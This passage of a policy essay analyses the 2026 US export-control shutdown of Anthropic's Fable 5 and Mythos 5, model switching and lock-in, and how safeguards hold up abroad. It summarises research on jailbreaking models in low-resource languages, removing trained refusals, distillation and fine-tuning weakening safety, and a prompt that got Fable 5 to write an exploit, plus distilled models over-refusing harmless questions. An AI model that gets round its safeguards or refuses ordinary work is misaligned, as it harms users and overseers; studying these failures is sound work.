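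Some users appear to have evaded the rule. Anthropic alleged in 2026 that people linked to four Chinese developers held tens of thousands of false accounts after the rule took effect. An ownership rule is easier to enforce on a company that signs contracts in its own name. A bank cannot run its customer service on accounts that the supplier may close at any moment, but a laboratory collecting training data can replace the accounts it loses.

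### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations doing defensive cybersecurity work.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Lutnick. Eleven months earlier, he had said on television that American chips would make Chinese developers "addicted". The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not specify the security concern.

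A developer can block a country fairly well by checking where internet traffic comes from, but it cannot see a user's citizenship. It cannot tell a French engineer in California from an American colleague. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. Companies that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

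A report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, prompted the directive. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got round its safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks, and that every model the company tried could produce the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the directive denied foreigners capabilities they could get from a Chinese developer.

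The government's account is harder to establish because the letter was not public. Tech Policy Press reported that at least one security researcher who saw the Amazon work considered it defensive research, not a bypass. It also noted a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it.

Commerce relaxed the order in stages. In a second letter on 26 June, it exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction, and Anthropic restored that model to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government early access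 to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power.

Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cited three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which officials had told the industry that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

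### Where Fable 5's users went

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) measured what users did in the shutdown, a measurement the Chinese case lacks. It followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. All of them worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can record the model it used when a programmer submits a change to a shared project. The paper compared them with 8,908 programmers who used Opus 4.8, the next-best Claude model, and never Fable 5.

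Fable 5 accounted for 82.3% of the group's submissions while it was available and 0.9% during the shutdown. Most of the work, 74.6%, moved to Opus 4.8 in about a day. The programmers opened 4.8 submissions a day before the release, 5.0 during the shutdown and 5.2 after access returned. The share of submissions that project owners accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

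The acceptance rate could hardly have shown much, because more than 90% of submissions were accepted and, in a sample Hua checked, programmers had merged 95% of their own. It also doesn't measure whether Fable 5 helped people attempt harder work, though the programmers clearly kept working.

After the shutdown, only 26.9% of the programmers' submissions named Fable 5. This low share may have more ordinary causes than lost trust. Hua chose people who had tried the model in its launch days, when curiosity was highest. The new filter interrupted more coding tasks, and after 7 July subscribers had to pay extra for Fable 5. The data also cover only work done with Claude Code, so they would miss a programmer who moved to OpenAI or Kimi. They do show that the easiest replacement for one Anthropic model was another, which left the programmers with the same supplier.

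### Allied reactions and the money behind them

European politicians reacted within hours. *Between outrage and political pressure* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, as saying that "a country dependent on others for technology can be disconnected overnight". He named two French companies, the AI developer Mistral and the server rental company OVHcloud, as foundations for a European alternative. Gabriel Attal, another candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. In a milder response, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that the Commission was studying the effect on European users, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*.

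The French AI and Digital Council published the most developed early response, *Dependence Day?* (2026), three days after the letter. The council called the shutdown the "kill switch" that Europeans had long discussed, and listed smaller precedents. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after Washington sanctioned him in 2025. The council wanted governments to favour European suppliers when they buy, and to reserve part of Europe's public supercomputers for research on frontier models. It also warned that putting American companies' data centres in France would not prevent a shutdown, because the order binds the company wherever its machines are. The note gives no cost estimates.

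Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, described a rush for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself. New spending caused by the shutdown is harder to find. The Commission proposed a large package of measures on chips and cloud services in early June, ten days before the shutdown (DigiconAsia). The shutdown helped officials who wanted binding rules instead of voluntary pledges, but it did not cause the proposals. Britain had also launched the £500 million investment phase of its Sovereign AI Unit before the shutdown, in April.

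That summer, Mistral expanded a partnership with Microsoft to obtain more computing power in Europe. In August it introduced "European Compute Units", which pool companies' long-term commitments to get data centres built. On 24 August Mistral (2026) announced a collaboration with HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the events of June, but a simpler explanation is that demand for computing power was growing everywhere. Microsoft is also an American company, so it could receive the same kind of letter that Anthropic did.

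| Response | Date in 2026 | What it consisted of | Link to the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission package on chips and cloud | Early June | Proposed measures | None, it came earlier |
| Commission spokesperson | 14 June | Statement | Direct |
| French AI and Digital Council | 15 June | Proposals without a budget | Direct |
| Legion LegalTech | June | Lawsuit | Direct |
| Mistral | Summer | Commercial agreements | Possible but unproven |
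| Programmers in Hua's study | June | Measured switching | Direct, but to the same supplier |

Several commentators said that customers were already leaving. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were looking to "less erratic sources", and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expected countries to turn to Chinese models. These predictions are reasonable, but so far there is no public record of a ministry or bank cancelling an American contract and naming the directive as its reason, which would be evidence for them.

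### Access as a revocable privilege

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey argue that the episode shows countries without a frontier developer that their access to the best models is a privilege, which the producing state can withdraw in days, without notice and regardless of alliances. This differs from the ordinary risk of a supplier failing because the supplier is willing to serve but the law forbids it, and most contracts offer no remedy for that.

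They worry most about access being restored selectively. In June 2026 Washington chose who got Mythos 5 back first, and it could later ask a government to limit its technology dealings with China in return for uninterrupted access. Attackers would keep near-frontier tools through open-weight models or false accounts, so a country could lose the best models for defending its networks while attackers still used them against it.

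Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. It never cut off its allies, but the possibility was enough for Europe to build Galileo, China to develop BeiDou, and Russia to restore GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

Few countries can build their own frontier AI models as Europe built Galileo, its satellite navigation system. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. Isambard-AI, Britain's leading public AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts. Galileo could stay useful for decades, whereas a frontier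 model falls behind within months and its owner has to pay for a new one.

What they think a small state can realistically build is more modest:

| Capability | Indicative cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic servers running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a foreign model |
| Legal control over data and the power to audit systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |
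| Open-weight models adapted to national languages | Single-digit millions per model | Neglect by the market |
| Staff who can test and operate models | Tens of millions a year | Inability to judge or use what is available |

Older capabilities become cheap. Better methods alone halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability about every eight months, so it falls more than 20-fold over three years. A determined state can always have something like last year's model. Woodward and Rogoyski call this a floor and not parity, since the state's adversaries may have this year's model.

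They advise using two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, and keeping one open-weight model as a backup. The state should store the weights itself and own enough chips to run them. The chip requirement is demanding, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run Kimi K3. A country that has the weights but not the chips still needs someone else's cloud.

Even well-funded programmes leave much of a country's dependence in place. Woodward and Rogoyski cite CNAS's count of national AI projects, in which about 70% had a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners were American. A government that builds a data centre to escape American cloud companies and fills it with American chips now depends on the chip suppliers instead. Reports in July 2026 suggested that the US government might also restrict Chinese open-weight models. If it did, a country that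 follows American rules closely could lose both its main supplier and its open-weight backup because of US decisions.

### The case that little changed

Afek Shamir, an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, made the best case for the other side while the models were still cut off. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, predicted that Washington would restore access, partly because the order also covered the foreign employees whom American laboratories need to develop their models. Washington restored access within two weeks. Shamir also argued that Europe had lost little, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available, open-weight models were only months behind, and European governments had not yet built American frontier models deeply into their work.

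Hua's figures support this, at least for programmers. Even the French council conceded in a footnote that the most advanced models did not necessarily bring large productivity gains yet. The break-even example also supports this. The country loses 35 points if it goes without the foreign model for all five years, so it would lose about a third of a point in 19 days, and no government would build its own model to avoid so small a loss.

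The interruption matters only if it changes what governments expect. Suppose a government had put the risk of a lasting cutoff at 3% a year and now puts it at 6%. Its estimate of the risk over five years rises from 14% to 27%, and the most it should be willing to spend on building rises from about 10 to a little over 14. That increase is significant, but it would persuade only countries that were already close to building.

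Whether 6% is too high depends on whether the June 2026 cutoff was a one-off. Shamir thought that Washington may have wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because they were the most readily available tool, which would make the episode a domestic dispute that also affected foreign users. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse tools that have worked. On the day of the second letter, another American developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In November, Commerce extended its controls to remote use of American chips. These measures had different targets, but they make it harder to call the June order a one-off.

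### Deterrence and leverage after the cutoffs

The two episodes are weak tests of deterrence. Chinese organisations had released more than a hundred language models before OpenAI's warning, so neither the unofficial access nor its end explains why they started building them. The block gave domestic developers publicity and an opening with customers who had preferred a foreign product. These developers already had adequate products to sell, and they absorbed much of the cost of switching by offering free tokens and migration help. A supplier that withdraws at that stage helps its competitors. Chinese customers who had built on OpenAI's models would have been hurt more if it had left a year earlier, but there were fewer of them then.

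The directive probably encourages smaller countries to secure a fallback more than to build their own models. In the break-even example, a better fallback made building less attractive but also cut the loss that the supplier could threaten from 35 to 15. A country that follows Woodward and Rogoyski's advice would therefore keep buying American models and never build a frontier model. That would look like success for the dependence strategy, but the supplier would have lost more than half of its bargaining power. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the fallback would often be Chinese too.

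Washington could reassure such countries with published criteria, advance notice and exemptions for allies, all of which Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. The theory of dependence calls for commitments of this kind, which would limit Washington's freedom to threaten. They would do little to persuade China, which, as an adversary, has no reason to expect gentler treatment than France and Japan received when Washington switched off a model for them.

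Neither cutoff is an example of leverage, because neither supplier asked the affected countries for anything. OpenAI withdrew its service, and although the Commerce Department won concessions in June 2026, they came from Anthropic, which agreed to new filters and earlier government access to its models. The order was also too broad to threaten a particular country, since it cut off American customers. Blocking by location or ownership would be more precise. China's experience suggests that small developers and laboratories would get around such a block while large, law-abiding institutions mostly would not, so it would hurt banks, hospitals and ministries most and a rival's AI developers least.

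The clearest concession in this record comes from the United Arab Emirates. It accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of an agreement that includes a data-centre campus of up to five gigawatts. It wanted American chips, which it could not make itself. A government that wants only a good model has more alternatives, including models it can download.

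## How easily users switch models

A fallback protects a customer only if moving to it is quick and cheap. Programmers who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 were working again within about a day, but most of them moved to another Claude model. Switching to another company's model is a harder test of the lock-in claim, and economists have studied such switches mainly with records from OpenRouter, an American company that sells access to hundreds of models from many developers through one account and one API.

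### Quick to adopt, slow to leave

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, used three months of these figures to see what happens when a developer releases a better model. Use of the new model jumped immediately, then levelled off within a few weeks. This was true even of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google had not previously led the field.

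After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models lost no noticeable use. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced 3.7. Google's fast and cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash drew few users from any other model and seems to have been used for new work. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other events in the same weeks, but Claude's customers clearly tended to stay with Claude.

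The market leaders still changed often. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had only about 30% of its traffic in September, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each held first place at some point in the year. Many customers also used several models at once. Fradkin found that people using the coding tools Cline and Roo Code divided their work among Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

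Several companies often host the same open-weight model, and price strongly affects how much traffic each host gets. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host charging 10% less processed about 11% more tokens. OpenRouter's software chooses the host for some requests, so the estimate partly reflects its routing rules. Price mattered much less when users chose between different models. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, but closed models kept most of the traffic throughout 2025.

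*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper at New York University, estimated how much users switch within and between two groups of models, open and proprietary. It used data from August 2025 to February 2026. When the price of a typical product rose by 10%, its use fell by about 8%. Use of a competitor in the same group rose by about 1.3%, and use of a competitor in the other group rose by less than 0.1%.

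### Why OpenRouter's customers move so easily

An OpenRouter customer can change models by editing one name in a program. The customer needs no new contract, account or payment method, and the request format stays the same. Demirer and colleagues note that the customers are mostly app developers, many at young companies, and that programming accounts for nearly half of recent use. OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5%, which a company that has settled on one supplier can avoid by buying directly. The customers who stay are therefore probably still comparing suppliers.

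Switching models is easier on OpenRouter than almost anywhere else, so loyalty to a model there is strong evidence of loyalty elsewhere. Frequent switching on OpenRouter is much weaker evidence that banks and ministries would switch often.

### The shift of 2026

The barrier between open and proprietary models weakened around the time Lisk's data ended. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, estimated weekly traffic on OpenRouter and the share that went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

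| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Four American developers' closed models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The closed models' share of traffic fell sharply in the first half of 2026, even though their use nearly tripled. Total traffic grew by about 50 trillion tokens a week, and only 17% of the increase went to them. Existing customers did not leave in large numbers.

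Much of the usage on OpenRouter went to Chinese models, including usage by American companies. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that American companies on the platform sent 4.5% of their tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025 and more than 30% in every week from 8 February 2026. By mid-July the figure was 58%, according to Fortune (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that six of the nine most used models in the week to 22 November were Chinese and processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens. The other three, all American, processed 19 trillion.

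Token counts overstate how much spending has shifted. Taboga cites average 2025 prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. At those prices, if all other models are treated as open, the four American developers would have earned about 70% of spending in July 2026 from 23% of the tokens. Yicai Global also notes that Chinese developers struggle to turn their traffic into revenue because customers still pay for foreign models when a task is valuable.

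Some companies did move existing work to another model. Lindy, an American start-up that makes AI assistants, switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026, and its chief executive expected to save several million dollars within months, according to 许 in *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI*. Fortune (2026) reported in July that DoorDash, the food-delivery company, was preparing a limited test of a tool for ordering through an AI agent, and that its technology chief described a Moonshot model as both better and cheaper. Lindy's case matters more because the company moved a whole product that was already running on another supplier's model.

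### What keeps a business with its supplier

Larger companies seem to switch models less readily. Demirer and colleagues also had records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose customers are probably more established than OpenRouter's. The share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% to nearly 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still did over 90% of their work with a single model. OpenAI made almost all the widely used models on Azure at the time, so a firm that wanted Claude or Gemini would have needed another supplier. Individuals spread their use more widely, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 82.4% of 170 active users of chat assistants used more than one.

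Two investors' surveys from 2025 are consistent with the Azure records. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, found that only 11% of companies building on language models had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers, and 37% said they used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Some said agents had made it harder to switch. Both surveys came before the shift of 2026, and both investors benefit if customers seem loyal.

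Agents make switching harder because engineers adjust their instructions, permissions and tests to the habits of one model. A mistake that a person would hardly notice in a chat can make an agent useless. For example, if a new model misreads the old instructions once in every 100 steps, a 50-step task would go wrong about 40% of the time until someone rewrites the instructions.

Switching suppliers in the middle of a long session adds a smaller cost. A model has to process the whole history of a conversation before it can continue, and providers cache the result to avoid repeating the work. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, timed this with a small model on a laptop's graphics chip. A request with a history of about 65,000 tokens took 48 seconds without the cache and 0.2 seconds with it. A customer who switches mid-session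 loses the cache and its discount. At Kimi K3's price of $3 per million input tokens, and assuming a 90% discount for cached text, a history of 500,000 tokens costs $0.15 to continue with the same supplier and $1.50 to send to a new one. The customer pays the extra $1.35 once, and can avoid it by finishing the task before switching.

Stored memory could keep customers with a supplier for longer. Some suppliers keep a record of past work, or hold a company's documents in a database that their models can search. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), such services make leaving more expensive even as token prices fall. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools, makes switching easier because a company can keep its connections when it changes model, but logins and permissions often remain specific to one supplier.

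Banks, hospitals and government offices also have to approve a new supplier. They need to know where their data goes, who can audit the service and who is liable when it fails, and downloading a model's weights doesn't settle any of these questions. On LaunchLemonade, a platform for regulated industries, Claude and ChatGPT still led in early July 2026, according to 许. But Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was already among the top five, so the need for approval had not kept Chinese models out for long. Many American start-ups avoid part of the problem by using a Chinese model through a hosting company that keeps their data in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

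### Open-weight models across borders

Chinese developers also lead in downloads of open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and found that cumulative downloads of Chinese models passed those of American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026 the totals were 1.15 billion for China, 723 million for the United States and 163 million for Europe. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million.

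Download counts are a rough guide to use. Automated tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a company may download a large one once and serve millions of people. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three quarters of the downloads. Lambert also campaigns for more American investment in open models, so he has a reason to stress China's lead. But other measures also show Chinese models ahead. They processed 72.7% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026, and *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* reports that they made up 60.5% of open-weight use in scientific papers that relied on a single model family.

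Earlier leaders lost their position quickly. European models, mostly from Mistral, were the base for 58% of new adapted models in January 2024 but only 4% in February 2026. Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026, while Qwen rose from 1% to 69% in about two years. Llama's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% to zero in one year. These figures give no reason to think Qwen's lead is safer. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B and a recent Nvidia model had roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads Lambert and Brand set as a target for models of that size.

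*China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, Carnegie Endowment, 25 November 2026) reports that many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models. They need models they can afford, adapt to local languages and run on modest equipment, and American companies keep their best models on their own servers. Munga argues that this does not mean the developers are choosing China, because a competitive American product could win them back.

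Her main example is Sunflower, a multilingual Ugandan model. Its developer built it on Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma cost about the same to train, needed less computing power to run and could work on a phone. Developers could also train it on speech, which matters where many people cannot read well. This is only one developer, but like OpenRouter's customers in 2026, it kept its old work on the existing model and started new work on whichever model suited it best.

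### Chinese models on American chips

Most users outside China who choose a Chinese model do not need Chinese hardware. American cloud companies and hosting firms such as Together AI and Fireworks run the models on American chips. Bresnick counted at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, that offered DeepSeek's latest model in November 2026.

Chinese developers can also earn money from this hosting. Moonshot requires companies that host Kimi K3 to negotiate terms with it once their annual sales pass $20 million.

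The arrangement also limits how Beijing can use the popularity of Chinese models. A Kenyan company that uses DeepSeek through Amazon sends its data to Amazon, and Beijing cannot switch the service off. Washington has more power over that company than Beijing does, because it could order American clouds to stop hosting Chinese models. The company could then look for a host elsewhere, but that host would probably also use American chips. Washington's leverage over third countries comes from their dependence on American chips and clouds, whichever country's model they run.

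### Paid relays in China

Some Chinese users still reach American models through resellers called relay services, which developers also used before OpenAI's 2024 block. For the customer, a relay service works much like OpenRouter, and it often offers Chinese models alongside American ones. The operator can read everything that passes through and can secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer paid for.

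In 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, issued a public warning about relay services for American models. The warning suggests that enough people use relays to worry officials, but it doesn't show how many. Customers keep paying for them even though good Chinese models are cheap and legal, so some demand for American models has persisted despite the American suppliers' bans and China's own rules.

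This supports the uptake claim but gives the supplier little leverage. Relay customers are already forbidden to use the product, so threatening to cut them off adds little, and they can switch to another model on the same relay.

### Where switching is slow

The evidence on chips and on models can be combined into a rough comparison of the technology stack.

| Layer | What keeps customers | How quickly they have moved |
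|---|---|---|
| Chips for training | Custom CUDA code, weaker alternatives | Only partly, after four years |
| Chips for running models | Software and limited supply | About half of China's market in a few years |
| Hosts of open-weight models | Price, speed, reliability | Within days of a price change |
| Models on OpenRouter | Prompts and habit | Within weeks for new work |
| Models inside large companies | Contracts, approval, tuned agents | About a tenth changed supplier in a year |
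| Applications and agents with stored memory | Company records, connections, staff routines | Too new to measure |

Users switch fastest in the middle of the AI stack, where the models are, and slowest at the bottom and possibly the top. If Beijing allowed it, Chinese users would probably switch quickly to a foreign model slightly better than China's own. But they would switch back just as quickly to a better Chinese model, so the supplier would have to win them again with every release. Customers who can switch within weeks also have a good fallback, which weakens any threat to cut them off.

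A supplier that wanted lasting dependence would do better to sell agents and applications that accumulate a company's records and become part of its daily routine. That would be difficult in China because agents have to connect to the software employees already use. Chinese offices mostly use DingTalk, Feishu and WeCom, which belong to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and all three companies train their own models. In countries where most offices already use Microsoft's or Google's software, American suppliers start from a much better position.

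Even if existing customers were slow to switch, that would not be enough for deterrence either. American developers' traffic on OpenRouter kept growing in the first half of 2026, but more than 80% of the new traffic went to other developers. Chinese developers could likewise grow quickly by winning new work inside China, even if every bank that had adopted an American model kept it.

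## Safety tests of models used, altered or copied abroad

A customer who switches models also gets different safeguards. The fifth claim behind the dependence strategy is that a supplier's safeguards still apply when its model is used abroad. How far this is true depends on where the developer put them. Developers train some into the model's weights, mainly as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. They run others on their own servers, such as filters that check each request and answer.

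Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards. It reports that the safety instructions Anthropic adds to conversations on its website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A foreign bank that uses the model through the API has to write such instructions itself.

A foreign customer of a hosted model therefore gets the trained refusals and most of the filters. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the refusals, and a developer who distils a model gets at best an imitation of them.

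### Hosted models in other languages

Most safety training and testing uses English. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, cite a survey of 144 safety datasets, 113 of which were entirely in English.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested hosted models in English and seven African languages, including Hausa, Yoruba and Swahili. Native speakers corrected and adapted 986 prompts per language, most of them harmful requests. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each response complied, refused or missed the point.

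| Hosted model | Complied, English | Complied, African languages | Refused, English | Refused, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 78.7% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, complied more than twice as often in the African languages as in English. Gemini hardly complied more often, but it misunderstood 44% of the requests, twice its rate in English. Misunderstanding is not a reliable safeguard, because a newer version that understands the language better may also comply more often. Some of the benchmark's prompts were ones that GPT-5.2 had not readily refused, so the test was probably harder on GPT-5.2 than on the others. GPT-4.1's labels also agreed less often with native speakers in languages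 that have less written material, where accurate labels matter most.

Another test, *LSR* (2026), gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash harmful requests in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of them in English, 55% in Yoruba and 35% in Igala, which has around two million speakers. With 14 prompts per language, one answer changes a refusal rate by seven points, but the rates were higher in languages with more text.

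*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) suggests that models can distinguish harmful requests in less widely written languages but often fail to act on that distinction. Three families of small open-weight models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely written languages and 43.9% in the least written ones. Yet their internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones in nearly all of the 23 languages. If the same is true of larger models, developers could fix much of the problem without first improving the model's command of the language.

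Government tests have found smaller gaps between languages. The AI safety institutes of Singapore, Japan, Britain and several other countries tested two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. On privacy, English did worse than the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

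The institutes chose mostly languages with plenty of written material, such as French, Japanese and Mandarin, which explains much of the difference from the African results. Anthropic likewise reported minimal differences for its Mythos Preview model across seven widely spoken languages. But the averages include some poor results. For at least one of the two models the institutes tested, only about half the responses in Japanese, Korean and Swahili were acceptable when prompts were designed to trick it. In several languages, the models gave a warning and then partly helped. The automated judge often accepted such answers, and disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese responses.

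Users may also be able to improve on the supplier's work. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested how well models sort unsafe requests into ten categories of harm. A version of Sunflower, the Ugandan model built on Alibaba's Qwen, scored 58% in English and 55% in African languages on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken labels. Most of the hosted models and specialised safety filters scored lower. A model that labels a request correctly may still fail to refuse it, but a locally adapted Chinese model may be a Ugandan ministry's best tool for identifying local risks.

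### Open-weight models after alteration

Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested open-weight models whose refusals had been deliberately removed, using altered copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 that were already in circulation. They put 1,400 harmful requests to the models in each of 12 European languages. The original 8-billion-parameter model complied with 10% on average, and the altered copy with 59%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 3% and 68%. Trained refusals therefore offer little protection against a user who wants to remove them.

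The researchers then trained the altered copies to refuse again, using about 2,900 examples in each language. After this, the larger model complied with an average of 0.5% of harmful requests, less than the original did. With only the English examples, the average was 5.1%, and the rate in Slovenian was 19.8%. The smaller model did slightly better with English alone, so the researchers' conclusion that English is not enough rests mainly on the larger one. If an imported model's weights are public, a foreign ministry could use the same kind of training to make it safer than its developer did.

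Many users weaken a model's safeguards by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on ordinary, harmless instructions, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0.3% to about 16%. A developer who trains a model on a local language, or a bank that trains one on its own documents, is doing much the same thing. Such users should test again whether the model refuses harmful requests, but a small company may not know that it needs to.

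### Copies made by distillation

When a rival trains its model on a foreign model's answers, a method called distillation, the evidence so far mostly suggests that its model does not pick up the foreign model's caution. *DART* (2026) trained a small model to judge when people from different groups should be treated differently. The small model learned its teacher's reasoning but lacked the restraint that kept the teacher's explanations inoffensive until the researchers added a separate repair stage. They hypothesize that distillation copies explicit knowledge but loses unstated limits.

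Training a model on another model's refusals can also make it easier to trick. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini to train smaller models. Attempts to trick o1-mini succeeded only 3.1% of the time, but the smaller models became easier to trick after the training. Their training data included o1-mini's refusals but not the process that led to them.

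Distillation can weaken a student model's existing refusals even when the training material is harmless. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) distilled ordinary tasks into several families of models and found that they became more useful but also more willing to help with harmful requests. The study adjusted only a small part of each model's weights, so the size of the effect may differ when a developer retrains the whole model.

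In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models did better than the ordinary versions on one privacy test, leaking private information in 5.1% of cases compared with 22.4%. But they also refused more often without becoming much better at telling when they should. They refused 32% of harmless moral questions, up from 0.5%, and declined only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended.

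A model trained on another model's text may pick up its bad tendencies more readily than its good ones. *Imprinting* (2026) trained pairs of small models on text from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one of them more accepting of harm. The researchers filtered and rewrote the text, then gave the small models further safety training. Those trained on the harm-accepting version's text still avoided harm less than the others. When working as agents, they also picked a tool with a harmful name more often, under all six kinds of pressure tested.

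All these experiments used small student models, and automated judges scored much of the work. A company such as Moonshot does its own safety training after any distillation and can spend far more on that training. Still, the results give no reason to think that Chinese models trained on Claude's answers acquired its safeguards. A developer collecting examples of good programming would probably discard the refusals anyway.

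### American and British tests of Chinese models

If a model's safety does not carry over to a copy, the copy's safety depends on what the rival's developers do themselves. In the first widely reported test of this, in early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania sent DeepSeek's R1 model 50 prompts designed to get round its safeguards, and it blocked none of them (Fortune, 2025).

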